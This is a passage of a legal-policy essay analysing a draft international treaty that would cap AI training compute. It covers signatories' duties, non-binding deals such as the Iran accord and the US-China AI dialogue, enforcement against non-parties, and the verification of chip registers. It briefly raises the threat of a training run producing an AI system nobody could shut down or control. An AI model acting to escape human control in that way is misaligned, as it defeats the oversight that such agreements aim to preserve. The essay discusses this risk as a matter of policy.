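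A more serious objection concerns what the model can do. The draft controls training much more tightly than the use of existing models, and its authors accept that this would not be enough if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. The parties would then have to monitor the model's use, which is harder to verify. A signatory that trained such a model would make the agreement much less useful, even if it stayed below the ceiling afterwards. It could repair most of the damage by deleting the model, but other governments would have to trust that it had not kept a copy.

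Scher and colleagues also fear that a large run could produce a system that nobody could shut down. Such a system would plainly defeat the agreement. But Article 18 of the Vienna Convention refers to acts which "would" defeat a treaty, and nobody knows before a run what it will produce. The drafters were thinking of ceded territory and frontier forts, so they did not have to decide how large a risk would breach the article. A lawyer could reasonably argue that a small chance of a disaster on this scale should be enough, but this reading would go well beyond the article's history.

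Under a test of bad faith, a government that had planned the run for a year has a better defence than one that hurried to finish before the ban applied. The draft contains a presumption that unauthorised AI development above its limits aims at superintelligence, but this would not settle the question, because the presumption covers violations of the limits and a signatory is not yet subject to them.

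#### Published weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Once a state publishes them, people in other countries can copy them and the state cannot get them back. Scher and colleagues concede that parties could not feasibly stop people from using models whose weights are already public. The parties would only try to prevent large modifications to those models.

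If the published model was far beyond anything already available, the parties to the agreement would have accepted a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP while anyone could download a 10²⁶ FLOP model. The signatory could not undo this by ratifying the agreement and complying perfectly. This is close to Bradley's clearest case, in which a signatory destroys what it had agreed to return. The agreement would still prevent even larger runs, so a court might hesitate to say that publication had defeated it. But the argument for a breach is much stronger than when the state keeps the model to itself.

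The argument that publishing a model's weights is a breach fails if similar weights were already public. The effect of publication therefore depends partly on what other developers have released. A signatory could be in breach for publishing a model in January, even if publishing it in June would have been harmless because similar weights were public by then.

Intention is harder to establish. Developers publish weights to attract users or help researchers, and a government might support publication for ordinary economic reasons. To show manifest intent, its critics would need further evidence, such as an official's statement that the aim was to make the ceiling pointless.

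#### Undeclared chips

In the third variant, the state builds up a stock of undeclared chips before ratification. Owning them is not a breach, because even a party would have 120 days after entry into force to submit its register. A signatory that bought a million chips and later declared them all would have complied in full. Hiding chips to keep them off the register is different, because the draft forbids parties to conceal chips or split them up to avoid declaring them, and its preamble states that the agreement's stability "relies on the ability to verify the compliance of all Parties".

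A small hidden stock of chips is enough to exceed the ceiling. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. Under the assumptions they use for sixteen chips, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days, though a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than three years.

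Hiding chips does harm by making other governments uncertain. The draft would track new chips from the factory onwards, but chips sold before it took effect might have no reliable record. If a signatory moved these older chips to secret sites and destroyed the sales documents, its rivals could not be sure that a later register was complete, even if it was, and would have reason to hide chips of their own. The signatory could in principle undo this by declaring every chip, but it might be unable to prove that it had done so.

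This makes concealment a probable breach under the narrow test, because the other parties would lose the assurance they had joined to get. It is also the easiest of the three variants to condemn under a test of intention, since a government that falsifies its records will struggle to give an innocent explanation. Secrecy alone is not enough to establish a breach, because armies and intelligence agencies have ordinary reasons to hide their computers, and the draft allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites.

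Such a breach is hard to prove when it does the most harm, because nobody has discovered it. If other governments find the chips, they can show that there was a breach, but they have also regained much of the knowledge they had lost. Scher and colleagues sensibly advise governments not to build covert data centres even before an agreement exists, but the advice is not binding.

### Closing the gap in the text

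The draft gives signatories a reason to hurry, because a model finished before the agreement enters into force can stay in use, while the same model finished a day later would be illegal. A government that expected the agreement to succeed might therefore train as many large models as it could during the ratification debate, and the narrow test would probably allow this.

Negotiators could remove much of this incentive by choosing an earlier cut-off date, such as the day the conference adopts the text. Parties would then have to shut down any model above the ceiling that they had trained after that date. A state could still lawfully carry out a 10²⁶ FLOP run before ratification, but it would be wasting money if it meant to join. Negotiators could also have each signatory submit a provisional chip register when it signs, so that other governments could compare it with the final one.

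These rules would not stop a state that changed its mind. It could unsign one day, start the training run the next without breaching anything, and have the model two months later. If it started the run before sending the letter, unsigning would not excuse the breach. Under the interim obligation, an honest government would at least have to announce that it was leaving before it published the weights or hid the chips.

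## Agreements that are not legally binding, and what leaving one involves

Most of what governments have agreed about AI so far is in declarations, joint statements and fact sheets. These are political commitments, so a government that breaks one may lose trust or the other side's cooperation but does not violate international law.

### Telling a political commitment from a treaty

An agreement's legal status depends on whether the governments intended to create legal obligations, and the wording is usually the best evidence of that. In a treaty, "parties" agree that they "shall" do something, and the text "enters into force". Drafters of a political commitment tend to write that "participants" "intend" to do something. They leave out clauses on ratification, and they do not register the text with the United Nations, as the UN Charter requires for treaties. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975,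 on security and human rights in Europe, 35 governments noted that their text was not eligible for registration.

A single verb can determine whether a commitment is legally binding. The Paris climate agreement of 2015 is a treaty, but its drafters made only some of its sentences binding. On the last day of the talks, American officials noticed the word "shall" in the draft's sentence on rich countries cutting emissions across their whole economies, where they had expected "should". The organisers changed the word back as a technical correction, and Barack Obama later joined the agreement without seeking the Senate's approval.

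A text can be legally binding even if its title is modest. In 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain signed the minutes of a meeting about their territorial dispute. Bahrain's minister later said he had never meant to make a legal commitment. In 1994 the International Court of Justice ruled that the minutes were a binding agreement because they listed commitments that both governments had accepted.

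The interim obligation applies only to treaties. A government that endorses a political commitment therefore takes on no such obligation and has nothing to unsign, even if its president signs the text in public. It can announce that it is leaving, or just stop doing what it promised. There is also no exit gap, because participants are not bound to serve a notice period even if the text includes one.

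Governments can still create legal obligations around a political commitment. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because France had made them in a way that showed it intended to be bound. That reasoning is hard to apply to an explicitly voluntary text. A more reliable method is to put the binding parts in a separate document, as governments did with the Iran nuclear deal.

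### The Iran deal and the American exit

Iran concluded the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, China, Russia and the European Union. It agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons, and stockpile no more than 300 kilograms. It would also remove about two thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium.

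The 2015 Iran nuclear deal refers to "participants" and "voluntary measures", and nobody signed it. When Mike Pompeo, then a congressman, asked about its status, the State Department replied that the deal is "not a treaty or an executive agreement, and is not a signed document".

The arrangements around the deal were much firmer than the deal itself. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked whether Iran kept to the limits. They already had access to Iran's declared nuclear sites under a binding treaty, and Iran agreed to provisionally apply a protocol that gave them wider access. Six days after the deal, the UN Security Council endorsed it in resolution 2231. The Council "decided" when UN sanctions would end and how they could return, which bound every UN member, but it only "called upon" states to support the deal itself. Some lawyers argued that the resolution made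 the whole deal binding, but "calls upon" is weak support for a duty to keep American sanctions suspended.

On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the Iran nuclear deal, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. He did not have to notify a depositary or wait for a notice period to end. The United States reimposed sanctions in two stages, in August and November.

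Iran could not sue the United States for breaking the deal, so it sued under a treaty of friendship the two countries had signed in 1955. In October 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to remove obstacles to trade in medicine, food and parts for aircraft safety. The American government announced the same day that it would end that treaty as well, but ending it took a year.

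The other participants stayed in the deal but could not replace what Iran had lost. European governments set up a company to handle payments outside the American financial system, and it completed one transaction before they closed it in 2023. Iran kept to the limits for about a year after the American exit, then began to exceed them in the summer of 2019. In 2021 it stopped applying the inspection protocol and started enriching uranium to 60 percent. The inspectors estimated that it had about 440 kilograms enriched to that level by June 2025.

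By leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States lost the power to restore UN sanctions on its own. Under resolution 2231, any participant in the deal could complain to the Security Council that another was seriously failing to perform its commitments. The sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote, including the one that had complained. In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to use this power, arguing that the resolution still listed the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed, and the sanctions stayed lifted.

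Joe Biden tried to bring the United States back into the nuclear deal. In the talks that began in 2021, Iran asked for a guarantee that the next president would not leave again, which Biden could not give. The talks stalled in 2022. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. That August, Britain, France and Germany, which had never left the deal, made the complaint to the Security Council needed to restore UN sanctions. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes, and they returned at the end of September, although Iran, Russia and China said the Europeans had no right to restore them.

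The Iran nuclear deal shows that a political commitment can have precise limits, inspections and penalties, and that the consequences of leaving one can be uneven. Iran lost trade when the United States left, and faced UN sanctions again after it exceeded the limits itself. The main consequences for the United States were that it lost influence over its allies and that Iran distrusted it when it wanted to return. No court or council penalised it for leaving.

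### Declarations at the AI summits

The AI declarations are also political commitments, but they commit governments to far less. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to work together on identifying the risks and to meet again. Inspectors could check whether Iran held more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, but nobody could check compliance with the Bletchley Declaration in the same way, because it sets no limits. Others could say with confidence that a government had abandoned the declaration only if it refused all discussion of AI risks.

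At the second large summit after Bletchley, in Paris in February 2025, about sixty governments endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. China was among them, but the United States and Britain declined. Britain's government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Both countries had changed governments since the Bletchley Declaration, but neither renounced it. They had no legal reason to, and it is hard to identify anything they would have done differently after renouncing it.

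The United States and Britain then joined China and more than eighty other countries in endorsing the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The American position had changed little, since the US delegation told the same summit that it rejected global governance of AI. The declaration described its initiatives as voluntary, so endorsing it did not conflict with that position.

A large intergovernmental meeting that summer suggests one reason why such texts are thin. Its organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions in six months of consultations, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States took part only at working level. If most governments are more interested in getting AI than in limiting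 it, a declaration that all governments can endorse will probably contain few limits.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have also negotiated separately. Their officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after a summit between Biden and Xi Jinping, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024). Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results of these early talks modest, but in November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

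A second attempt began under Trump. After he visited China in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reported that the White House had not yet formally announced it. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York. CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reported that China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations.

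Xi then made a state visit to the United States. As it ended on 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House announced one in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Both descriptions are defensible because the governments issued separate lists of results rather than a joint text. China's list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh.

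The two versions are close but not identical:

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The most visible difference is the name for AI. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, but Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general because he dislikes the older term (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*). The White House said that both sides had agreed to the new term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's list does not mention this agreement and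 uses "AI" throughout.

The name hardly matters if the two governments mean the same thing, but the missing definition of an incident is a bigger problem. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as one. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Suppose an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers by mistake. The American government could decide this was too minor to report, and China could not show that the United States had broken its word.

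Treaty negotiators would have had to deal with some of these problems, though they might have failed to agree. They would normally produce one text, or versions in two languages that both sides had checked against each other, and a government lawyer would have asked how "incident" was defined.

### What happened in November

On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported Bessent's plans for a US-China dialogue in Shenzhen, where Asia-Pacific leaders were about to meet. The two countries would share methods for testing AI and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents.

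Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". A longer Chinese-language report by 杨 and 王, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), adds that Trump proposed more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". In their account, only Trump used that term, while Xi spoke of artificial intelligence.

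Bessent announced a more definite result the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said in an interview that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The second promise is much narrower. It would allow an AI system to choose targets by itself once a person had ordered the operation, which the first would seem to forbid. Neither promise appears in the two Xinhua reports, which include only a general remark by Xi about human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government had explained how the understanding would work more than a week after the meeting.

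The leaders discussed AI when they met in November, but whether the "next exchange" of the dialogue took place is doubtful. Neither the Xinhua reports nor the account of Bessent's interview mentions a session of the dialogue, any sharing of testing methods or a working alert channel. He Lifeng attended the leaders' meeting and Bessent had travelled to Shenzhen, so they could have held a session without announcing it. Or the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. The September promise is worded so loosely that either would fulfil it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

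The dialogue has not reduced competition between the two countries. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. On the day of the meeting, Trump told APEC leaders that AI's risks needed careful management but that his government would resist measures that stifled the technology, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). The September commitment was only to talk, so neither the restrictions nor the speech broke it.

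### The case for leaving an agreement non-binding

The most obvious advantage of a non-binding agreement is speed. The Iran deal's main measures took effect in January 2016, six months after the negotiators finished. Trump and Xi announced an incident channel about four months after agreeing to hold a dialogue. By contrast, two years after the Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature, only the EU had ratified it. Comparing the convention with the dialogue is not entirely fair, since governments can always agree quickly to talk, but the comparison with the Iran deal is fair because that deal was long and highly technical.

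A president also does not need the Senate's approval to make a non-binding agreement. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to proceed with a resolution against the Iran deal, two short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster by the deal's supporters, so the deal went ahead. As a treaty, it would have needed 67 votes in favour, and only 42 senators supported it. Since 2023, the State Department has had to report significant non-binding agreements to Congress, but Congress does not have to approve them.

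Participants can revise a political commitment without asking their legislatures again. The Iran deal's joint commission, for example, later agreed that uranium stuck in processing equipment, where Iran could not recover it, would not count towards the 300-kilogram limit. Easy revision would be valuable for a compute threshold, because algorithms improve each year and the same number of FLOP can then train a more capable model.

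Non-binding agreements may also suit governments that distrust each other. Chinese officials in the 2024 talks treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the article that they naturally saw any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". A government with that suspicion risks less by accepting a proposal it can drop the next day. The American government has its own suspicions. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed the September agreement but insisted that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reports, so he would presumably have objected to a treaty.

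Companies can also make promises that are not legally binding. In July 2023, seven American AI developers gave the White House voluntary pledges on safety.

### The case against

If a government can easily leave an agreement, joining it reveals little about what that government intends to do. The United States endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, declined the Paris statement and endorsed the New Delhi one within two and a half years. Another government would learn little from these decisions about how the United States would regulate AI. A treaty is better evidence, because a president who wins over 67 senators has put a great deal of political effort into it and shown that the other party at least partly supports it.

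The Iran deal was an exception, since Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and removed a reactor's core before sanctions were lifted. Those steps were convincing because Iran gave up something valuable and other governments could see it. The AI declarations have not required anything comparable.

The next government can also easily reverse a political commitment. In March 2015, during the Iran talks, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that a future president could revoke a deal made without Congress "with the stroke of a pen". Trump did so three years later. The senators' warning was partly self-fulfilling, since their party's opposition was the main reason the deal was fragile. But Iran's negotiators could not change that opposition, and a non-binding text gave them no protection from it.

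Trump could have left a treaty too, as his decision to leave the UN climate convention shows. But if the Iran deal had been a treaty that required a year's notice to leave, Iran and the Europeans would have had until May 2019 to negotiate, and American sanctions would have been unlawful in the meantime. A year is not long, but Iran kept to the nuclear limits for about that long even after the United States left.

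A new government can also end a political commitment through neglect. Sullivan said he advised Trump's incoming team to continue the AI talks with China that had begun in Geneva. The two governments did not agree to start a new dialogue until May 2026, two years after the Geneva meeting, and neither had to announce that the old one had ended.

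## Enforcement against a state that stays out

A state that declines to join an agreement has no obligations under it, but members may still be able to act against its citizens or pressure its government. The Rome Statute's members have a court that can try foreigners for crimes committed on a member's territory. An agreement on training runs would leave its members with far fewer means of enforcement, because the run would take place inside the state that stayed out.

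### How the court reaches citizens of other states

Under Article 12 of the Statute (reprinted in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*), the court can normally act if either the state where the conduct occurred or the accused person's state of nationality has accepted its jurisdiction. The Security Council can refer a situation to the court without either state's consent, as it did with Darfur.

By staying out, the United States avoided the court's jurisdiction over nationals of member states, but not its jurisdiction over crimes committed on their territory. In Iraq, which is not a party, the prosecutor could examine claims that British soldiers had abused Iraqi detainees, because Britain is a party, but could not examine similar claims about Americans. In Afghanistan, which joined in 2003, the court had jurisdiction over both British and American forces.

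The notice of May 2002 ended any duty the United States had, as a signatory, to help the court, but an American accused of committing a war crime in Afghanistan was as exposed to prosecution by the court as before.

### The objection that the court binds outsiders

Elsea sets out the American objection and the usual replies. The United States argues that a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, so a court that tries a non-party's citizens in effect binds the non-party. The court's supporters reply that it tries people, not states. The Statute does not require the United States to arrest anyone for the court or do anything else.

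Territorial jurisdiction is also ordinary. If an American kills someone in Paris, a French court can try him without U.S. consent, and nobody concludes that French criminal law binds the United States. On this view, France merely lets the International Criminal Court use a power France already has.

The objection is stronger when the accused was carrying out official policy, because the court would then in effect be judging a government's decision. The legal scholar Ruth Wedgwood, whom Elsea cites, also found no precedent, except after a war, for states handing their criminal jurisdiction to another tribunal without the consent of the other states affected. The Nuremberg trials, which supporters cite as a precedent, followed a war.

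Even so, neither argument shows that the Statute imposes a duty on the United States. A lack of precedent is a weak reason to think that states may not do jointly what each may do alone. If the court needed the consent of the accused person's government, any government could protect its officials by not joining. The Biden administration made the objection harder to maintain when it shared evidence of Russian crimes in Ukraine, because the court's jurisdiction over Russians also depends on where the crimes took place.

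### The Afghanistan investigation

In November 2017 the prosecutor asked for permission to investigate alleged crimes in Afghanistan by the Taliban, Afghan government forces and American soldiers. According to the human rights federation FIDH, the request also covered alleged crimes by members of the CIA at secret detention sites in Afghanistan, Poland, Romania and Lithuania, which are all parties to the Rome Statute. Judges refused in April 2019 because they thought an investigation would not serve the interests of justice, but the appeals judges overruled them in March 2020.

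The court had decided that it could investigate Americans, but it never charged one. In 2021 a new prosecutor, Karim Khan, gave the American part of the investigation low priority. He cited the difficulty of obtaining evidence, according to ABC News' *International Criminal Court limits Afghanistan investigation to Taliban crimes* (2026). The ICC's *Decision closing the situation in the Islamic Republic of Afghanistan* (2026) records that prosecutors applied for only one set of arrest warrants in the investigation, for persecution by the Taliban after they took power in 2021.

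The judges closed the original investigation with that decision on 12 November 2026, after moving the Taliban cases to a new one. They referred to "significant limitations" on the prosecution's ability to investigate and secure evidence. Prosecutors have appealed and seem to have a good case. Priya Urs and Miles Jackson explain in EJIL: Talk!'s *Pre-Trial Chamber II of the ICC Closes (or Attempts to Close?)* (2026) that under the court's regulations the prosecutor must first determine that no further work is likely. The prosecutor had said in August that giving notice of this would not be appropriate while the dispute continued.

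The closure does not give Americans immunity. The regulations allow the prosecutor to resume the investigation, and The Express Tribune's *Judges close part of ICC Afghanistan investigations* (2026) notes that the Statute has not changed.

The judges acted while the court was under American sanctions. Rawadari's *The ICC Must Reverse the Closure of the Original Afghanistan Situation* (2026), a statement by Afghan civil society groups, warns that the closure may look like a retreat but does not claim that the sanctions caused it. Outsiders cannot tell how much the sanctions influenced the decision. The lack of American cooperation was a serious obstacle regardless, because the court has no police and the United States holds much of the evidence about the CIA. Staying out of the Rome Statute did not put Americans beyond the court's jurisdiction, but it freed their government from any duty to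 help the court, which has so far protected them nearly as well as being outside its jurisdiction would have.

### A training run inside a state that stays out

The International Criminal Court has jurisdiction over war crimes committed on the territory of a party to the Rome Statute. Territorial jurisdiction would not help the members of an AI agreement prosecute a training run if the data centre, the developer and its staff were all in a state that had stayed out, because nothing would have happened on a member's territory. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the agreement cannot create a duty for that state without its consent, and Article 35 requires the state to accept any such duty expressly and in writing.

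Members would still have power over any work done on their own territory. A developer might rent chips or employ engineers in a member state, and Scher and colleagues want each member to be responsible for any part of prohibited research that happens within its borders. Members could also bar the developer from selling the finished model to their residents, which would make a large training run less profitable but would not prevent it.

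A limit on training could in theory become customary law and bind states outside the agreement, but a state that objected from the start would normally be exempt. The Security Council could act faster, since it can impose duties on every UN member. In 2004 it required all of them to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. But the United States and China can veto a resolution on training runs, just as they can veto a referral to the court.

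An absent state also does more damage to a training limit than to a court. The court can try a Congolese militia leader whether or not the United States is a member, but a single large training run by a non-member might defeat the purpose of a training limit. The website If Anyone Builds It, which publishes another draft treaty against superintelligence, compares the danger from a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory to that of "a mass thermonuclear exchange". Its commentary says the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has kept down the number of nuclear states, but notes that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining and North Korea acquired them after leaving. If the danger from superintelligence is that great, an AI agreement with the same record would have failed.

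### Trade restrictions and sanctions

Members of an AI agreement would therefore have to rely on pressure, and trade is the obvious place to start. Under the draft on If Anyone Builds It, only parties could own or operate the chips and chip factories that might lead to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues propose export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them, followed if necessary by economic sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. They would also offer states incentives to join, such as security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

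International law leaves governments fairly free to restrict trade with a state that stays out of an agreement. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that an American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule against intervention, because a state need not keep trading with another unless it has promised to. Trade treaties contain many such promises, but they usually have exceptions for security.

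Export controls are harder to make tight enough. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, so 1,000 would have cost about $31 million, which almost any government could afford. Even at a modest 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, they would pass the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft in about a month. Customs officers would have to stop nearly every smuggled shipment, and they could do nothing about chips the state already had.

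The Scher draft also gives a state with many chips a reason not to join. A party that wants to withdraw must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, remove its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory or permanently disable them. A state that never joined would have no duty to give up anything. A government willing to respect the ceiling, but wanting to keep the option of leaving, might therefore do better to promise to do so without joining.

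A state that stays out would also lack two protections that the draft gives to parties. A party accused of a violation has five days to explain itself, and it can complain if another party misuses force against it.

### Force as a last resort

The United States, which is not a party to the Rome Statute, threatened force when Congress authorised the president to free Americans held by the court. Article XII of the Scher draft would instead allow members to use force against non-members and against each other.

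A party could act under Article XII if it had credible evidence that anyone was working towards superintelligence or was about to start. Its "Protective Actions" could include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, it would have to try other means first, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would review each action and could penalise any that were unnecessary or disproportionate.

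Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. The Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Article XII resembles the law of self-defence in some ways, but what triggers it is very different:

| | Self-defence under the Charter and customary law | Article XII |
|---|---|---|
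| Trigger | An armed attack, or in many governments' view an imminent one | Credible evidence of work aimed at superintelligence, or of an imminent intention to start it |
| Limits | Necessary and proportionate | Necessary and proportionate, with no annexation or regime change |
| Report | To the Security Council, immediately | To the public, as soon as security permits |
| End | When the need has passed or the Security Council has taken the necessary measures | When the coalition certifies that the work has stopped, or the acting party decides that the threat has ended |

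Training a model is not an armed attack, even if it is reckless. The classic test for striking before an attack comes from Daniel Webster, who as American secretary of state in 1841 required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A training run just above 10²⁴ FLOP could hardly meet that test, since developers had finished dozens of larger runs by the middle of 2025 without a catastrophe.

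Some governments and lawyers would accept a looser test, under which a threat is imminent if the victim is about to lose its last chance to stop it. This test is probably the best legal argument for Article XII. If nobody could control a superintelligence once it existed, the last chance would come before training ended. But the looser test still assumes somebody intends to attack. A government that trains a model hoping to cure diseases has no such intention, and nobody could prove beforehand that its run would be the fatal one.

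George W. Bush's administration tried to stretch the law in a similar way when it proposed, in its 2002 National Security Strategy, to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to weapons of mass destruction, as Jorgensen discusses. Many governments rejected the idea, and in 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General advised states that feared a more distant threat to take their case to the Security Council. William Taft, the State Department's legal adviser under Bush, maintained that "a state is not subject to international law unless it agrees to be". A government outside an AI agreement could quote him if other states told it to stop training AI models.

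Unlike a party, a non-party would not have agreed in advance that others could strike its data centres, or promised not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. Lawyers disagree about whether even a party can validly agree to such strikes in advance, and the Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. If the strike was unlawful, the non-party and its allies could themselves invoke Article 51 of the Charter and fight back. The wording of Article XII is also faulty, because it allows action against non-parties for work "in violation of" the agreement, which a non-party cannot violate.

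Scher and colleagues argue that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty provides. Similar agreements often leave this unsaid. Scher and colleagues prefer to state it because their agreement depends on deterrence, which works better if everyone knows what would provoke a strike. Stating it also allowed them to write limits into the agreement. They think force has to be available even against governments that wrongly expect superintelligence to be beneficial.

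The argument about deterrence is reasonable, and a strike with limits is better than one without. But a government that expected to benefit from superintelligence would also reject the reason for the strike, and would probably respond as it would to any other attack. The limits are also weaker than they look, because the Executive Council would review a strike only afterwards, and the United States would presumably have to agree before the Council could condemn an American strike.

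Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian centrifuges. These show that powerful states sometimes attack weapons programmes, but not that the law allows it. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn the attack. A lawful version of Article XII would need the Council's authorisation each time, or a change in the law of self-defence that most states accepted.

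### Who could press whom

The pressure on a state outside the agreement would depend heavily on who controlled the chips. In early 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers that the research group Epoch AI could identify, and China had about 15 percent. Both have added a great deal of computing power since. American companies design most of the world's AI chips but rely on foreign suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and two South Korean companies produce most of the specialised memory.

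If the United States stayed out of an agreement, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could in theory cut off its supply of new chips. They are very unlikely to, because they depend on American protection and ASML's machines contain American parts. China has some leverage. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, and in 2025 the United States made trade concessions to get China to suspend new export restrictions on them for a year. Even a complete cut-off of new chips would leave the United States with those already in its data centres. A cluster of 100,000 chips, running at the speed assumed above, would exceed the Scher draft's ceiling in about seven hours. Other governments are unlikely to bomb such a cluster, because the United States has nuclear weapons.

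China is more vulnerable to trade restrictions, but it has trained powerful models in spite of them. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. Huawei now makes Chinese alternatives, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the ceiling. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A coalition without China could probably limit the size of Chinese training runs, but it could not keep them below 10²⁴ FLOP. China also has nuclear weapons, so force is no more realistic against it than against the United States.

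A smaller state would be in a much weaker position, especially if the United States and China acted together, because it would then have almost nowhere else to buy chips. Scher and colleagues expect that such a coalition could bring in nearly every other state. This is plausible for states with few chips, but some smaller states are acquiring them quickly. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised one company in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each. The United States could refuse the next licence, but a run on 35,000 chips would pass the ceiling in less than a day, even at the same modest speed. Once a state has that many chips, an export ban comes too late to prevent the run, though other governments can still threaten the state's economy or try to seize or destroy the chips.

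## Verification before and after a state is bound

When the United States disowned its signature of the Rome Statute in 2002, hardly anyone discussed verification, meaning checks on whether a state is keeping to an agreement. Under the Statute, investigators collect testimony, documents and remains after the crimes, rather than inspecting for crimes in progress. A government also cannot secretly break its duty to hand over suspects, because the court asks for a person and the government either surrenders him or does not. When Vladimir Putin visited Mongolia in September 2024 and left, the judges did not need an inspector to establish that Mongolia had failed to arrest him. Even a secret promise never to surrender an American would come to light once the court asked for one.

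A government could quickly break a limit on training without outsiders noticing. Scher and colleagues calculate that 10,000 H100 chips would take about 28 hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in their draft agreement. The trained model would be a file that people can copy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust their rivals to do the same, so a treaty without checks might never attract the states it most needs.

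### Registers of chips

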